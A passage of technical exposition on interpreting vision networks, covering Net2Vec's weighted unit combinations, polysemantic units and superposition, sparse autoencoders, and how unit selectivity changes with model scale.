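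A single unit can also respond to several concepts. Some units responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles, as one would expect of a wheel unit. Another responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so calling it a wheel unit would be accurate only for cars.

### The best unit against the best weighted combination

Pooling detections treats every chosen unit alike. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead learned a weight for each unit, so a unit could also count against a concept. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the Broden images. To outline a concept such as wheels, they marked where each unit exceeded its top 0.5% threshold and added up the weights of the units active at each position:

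outline = positions where Σ *w*ₖ *m*ₖ > 0

where *m*ₖ is 1 if unit *k* exceeds its threshold there and 0 otherwise. A second version decided whether an image contained the concept at all, using a weighted sum of each unit's average activation. The researchers learned the weights on one set of images and compared the result with the best single unit on another.

The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

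| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

In networks trained with labels, combinations scored two to four times as high on average as single units did.

For a quarter of concepts in conv5, a single unit did better than the learned combination of units, but this doesn't mean that one unit holds the whole concept. A combination can always match a single unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so it does worse only when the learning went wrong. Fong and Vedaldi traced most such cases to concepts with few training examples or an average size below 1% of the image.

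A few units were enough for most of the gain. When the researchers limited the number of units, outlining a concept worked best with about eight of the 256 for parts and materials and 16 for objects. Deciding whether a concept was present took up to about 50 units for most kinds of concept. These figures are averages for each kind, so the numbers for wheels, which Broden counts as parts, and water, which it counts as an object, may differ.

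The units that best detected a concept on their own usually also had large weights in the combinations. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with higher IoUs had significantly higher positive weights. A unit's label can therefore be a good clue to where a concept is represented, even if the unit is only part of the representation.

Treating the weights as directions also shows which concepts the layer represents similarly. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The direction for outlining wheels had a similarity of 0.86 with the one for bicycles and 0.66 with the one for motorbikes. The direction for deciding whether wheels were present was closest to those for headlights (0.66) and cars (0.53). So a direction for wheels, like a wheel unit, can also pick up things that appear with wheels.

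The comparison needs caution for two reasons. The scores for outlines count only images that contain the concept, so false alarms on other images don't lower them. And the weights show that someone can extract a concept from the layer, but the network's later layers may not do so. Showing that they do would require changing the activations along the learned direction and measuring the effect on the classes.

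The results are consistent with the rotation test. Units match concepts much better than random directions do, but a direction chosen for a concept usually matches it better than any single unit does.

### How a layer can represent more concepts than it has units

Fong and Vedaldi point out that a network usually needs far more concepts to interpret a scene than a layer has units. The Broden dataset alone lists more than four times as many concepts as AlexNet's conv5 has units. This could explain why some units are polysemantic. Mu and Andreas found that about a third of the units were polysemantic in the layer they inspected. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

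A small example shows how two units can represent three concepts. Suppose that wheels activate unit A, dogs activate unit B, and water activates both:

| In the image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three with ordinary weights, biases and ReLU:

- wheels = max(0, A − B)
- dog = max(0, B − A)
- water = max(0, A + B − 1)

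Water correctly gives 0, 0 and 1, and wheels and dogs also give the correct outputs. This would be impossible without ReLU, because a weighted sum that gives zero for an empty image, for wheels and for dogs must have weights of zero, so it also gives zero for water.

Using fewer units than concepts can cause errors. If wheels and a dog appear together, both units are active and the next layer detects only water. This hardly matters if the two rarely occur in the same place. An unusually strong response can also cause an error. A wheel response of 2 instead of 1 gives A + B − 1 = 1, so the next layer detects water that isn't there. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the more general point that scaling up the activations in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off. The meaning of a direction in such a network can therefore change with its strength.

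The example also shows how labels and ablation can mislead. Network dissection might label both units "water" if water covers more of the images than wheels or dogs do. Removing unit A, despite its "water" label, would stop the network from recognising wheels and make it mistake water for a dog.

The best-known candidate for superposition in an image network is the GoogLeNet car unit that combines windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that this unit connects strongly to many units in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs, rather than to a separate car unit. They suggest that this frees units for other purposes, and that later layers can still recover the car response because cars and dogs seldom appear together. If so, a concept can have its own unit in one layer and be spread over many in the next.

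The weights are good evidence that the car response reaches the dog units, but weaker evidence that later layers recover it. One could test whether they do by changing only the car part of the dog units' activations and checking whether the car classes' scores change.

If concepts share units because units are scarce, more concepts should have their own unit in a wider layer. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and found many more concepts with a matching unit. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Scarcity may be part of the explanation, but the number of concepts may have levelled off because no others helped with the task, or because the Broden dataset had no labels for them.

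### Searching for better directions with sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec needs images with the concept marked, so it can find directions only for concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It turns a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of features *f*, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *b*ᵢ + Σ *e*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ)

rebuilt *a*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ + Σ *d*ⱼᵢ *f*ᵢ

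Here the *e*'s, *d*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s are learned numbers. The *d*'s for one feature form a direction in the layer. Training reduces

Σ (*a*ⱼ − rebuilt *a*ⱼ)² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the total of the features small. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

In the example with two units, an autoencoder with three features could rebuild the activations (1, 1) from its wheel and dog features together, or from its water feature alone. If each feature's direction has length 1, the feature activations add up to 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so the penalty is lower for water. Water is the right answer as long as wheels and dogs rarely appear together.

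Work from 2025 and 2026 on vision models offers some evidence that such features describe what a network represents. In GoogLeNet, for example, the features progress from animal parts to particular animals. There is less evidence that they cause the network's classifications, since suppressing a single feature in the aircraft classifier barely changed the correct class's probability on average. Neither result shows that the features match concepts better than raw units do.

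A fair comparison would also have to account for the number of candidates. An autoencoder with 4,096 features has 16 times as many chances to match a concept as a layer of 256 units. Scoring 4,096 random directions as well would show how much of any improvement comes only from having more candidates.

### Do units become more selective in larger models?

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026) that as models grow, some units become more selective and others less. If superposition results from a shortage of units, one might expect units in general to become more selective.

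The researchers studied transformers, so the units are not convolutional filters. The image models had 80 million to 5 billion weights and 40,000 to 600,000 units. The researchers ran the same 50,000 generated images through two models and measured how closely the activations of every pair of units, one from each model, rose and fell together across positions. They kept a pair if each unit was the other's closest match, and called these shared units "Rosetta neurons".

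The number of shared units grew with model size, but more slowly than the total:

shared units = *c* × (all units)^*α*, with *α* between about 0.5 and 0.7

With *α* = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the proportion of its units that are shared is about 40% as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

To measure how selective units in the vision model OpenCLIP are, the researchers took the 20 images that most activated each unit and marked the active areas. They then used GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, to judge whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As models grew, the percentage of units that passed this test rose among the shared units and fell among the rest.

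Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for limited units. They assume that the usefulness of the *r*th most useful feature is proportional to *r*^−*β*, with *β* above 1, and that separating a feature from others brings diminishing returns. With *N* units, the number of features that get clean units under the best allocation is proportional to *N*^(1/*β*). If *β* is 2, for example, four times as many units give twice as many clean features. The remaining features stay mixed in combinations that differ between models, which makes their units hard to match.

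This fits the measurements, but the judgements rest on each unit's top images, which show little about its weaker responses. The researchers treat the results as relative trends, not exact rates. Part of the gap between the groups may also come from the matching, since a unit that responds to one common thing is easier to match. This effect alone would not explain why the gap widens with size.

The result may help to explain why *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* earlier found that single units were no easier to interpret in larger networks. An average over all units would mostly reflect the growing majority that are not shared, and could hide a smaller group that had become easier to name. Dravid and colleagues did not track individual visual concepts across model sizes, so it is unclear whether wheel and water units belong to that group.
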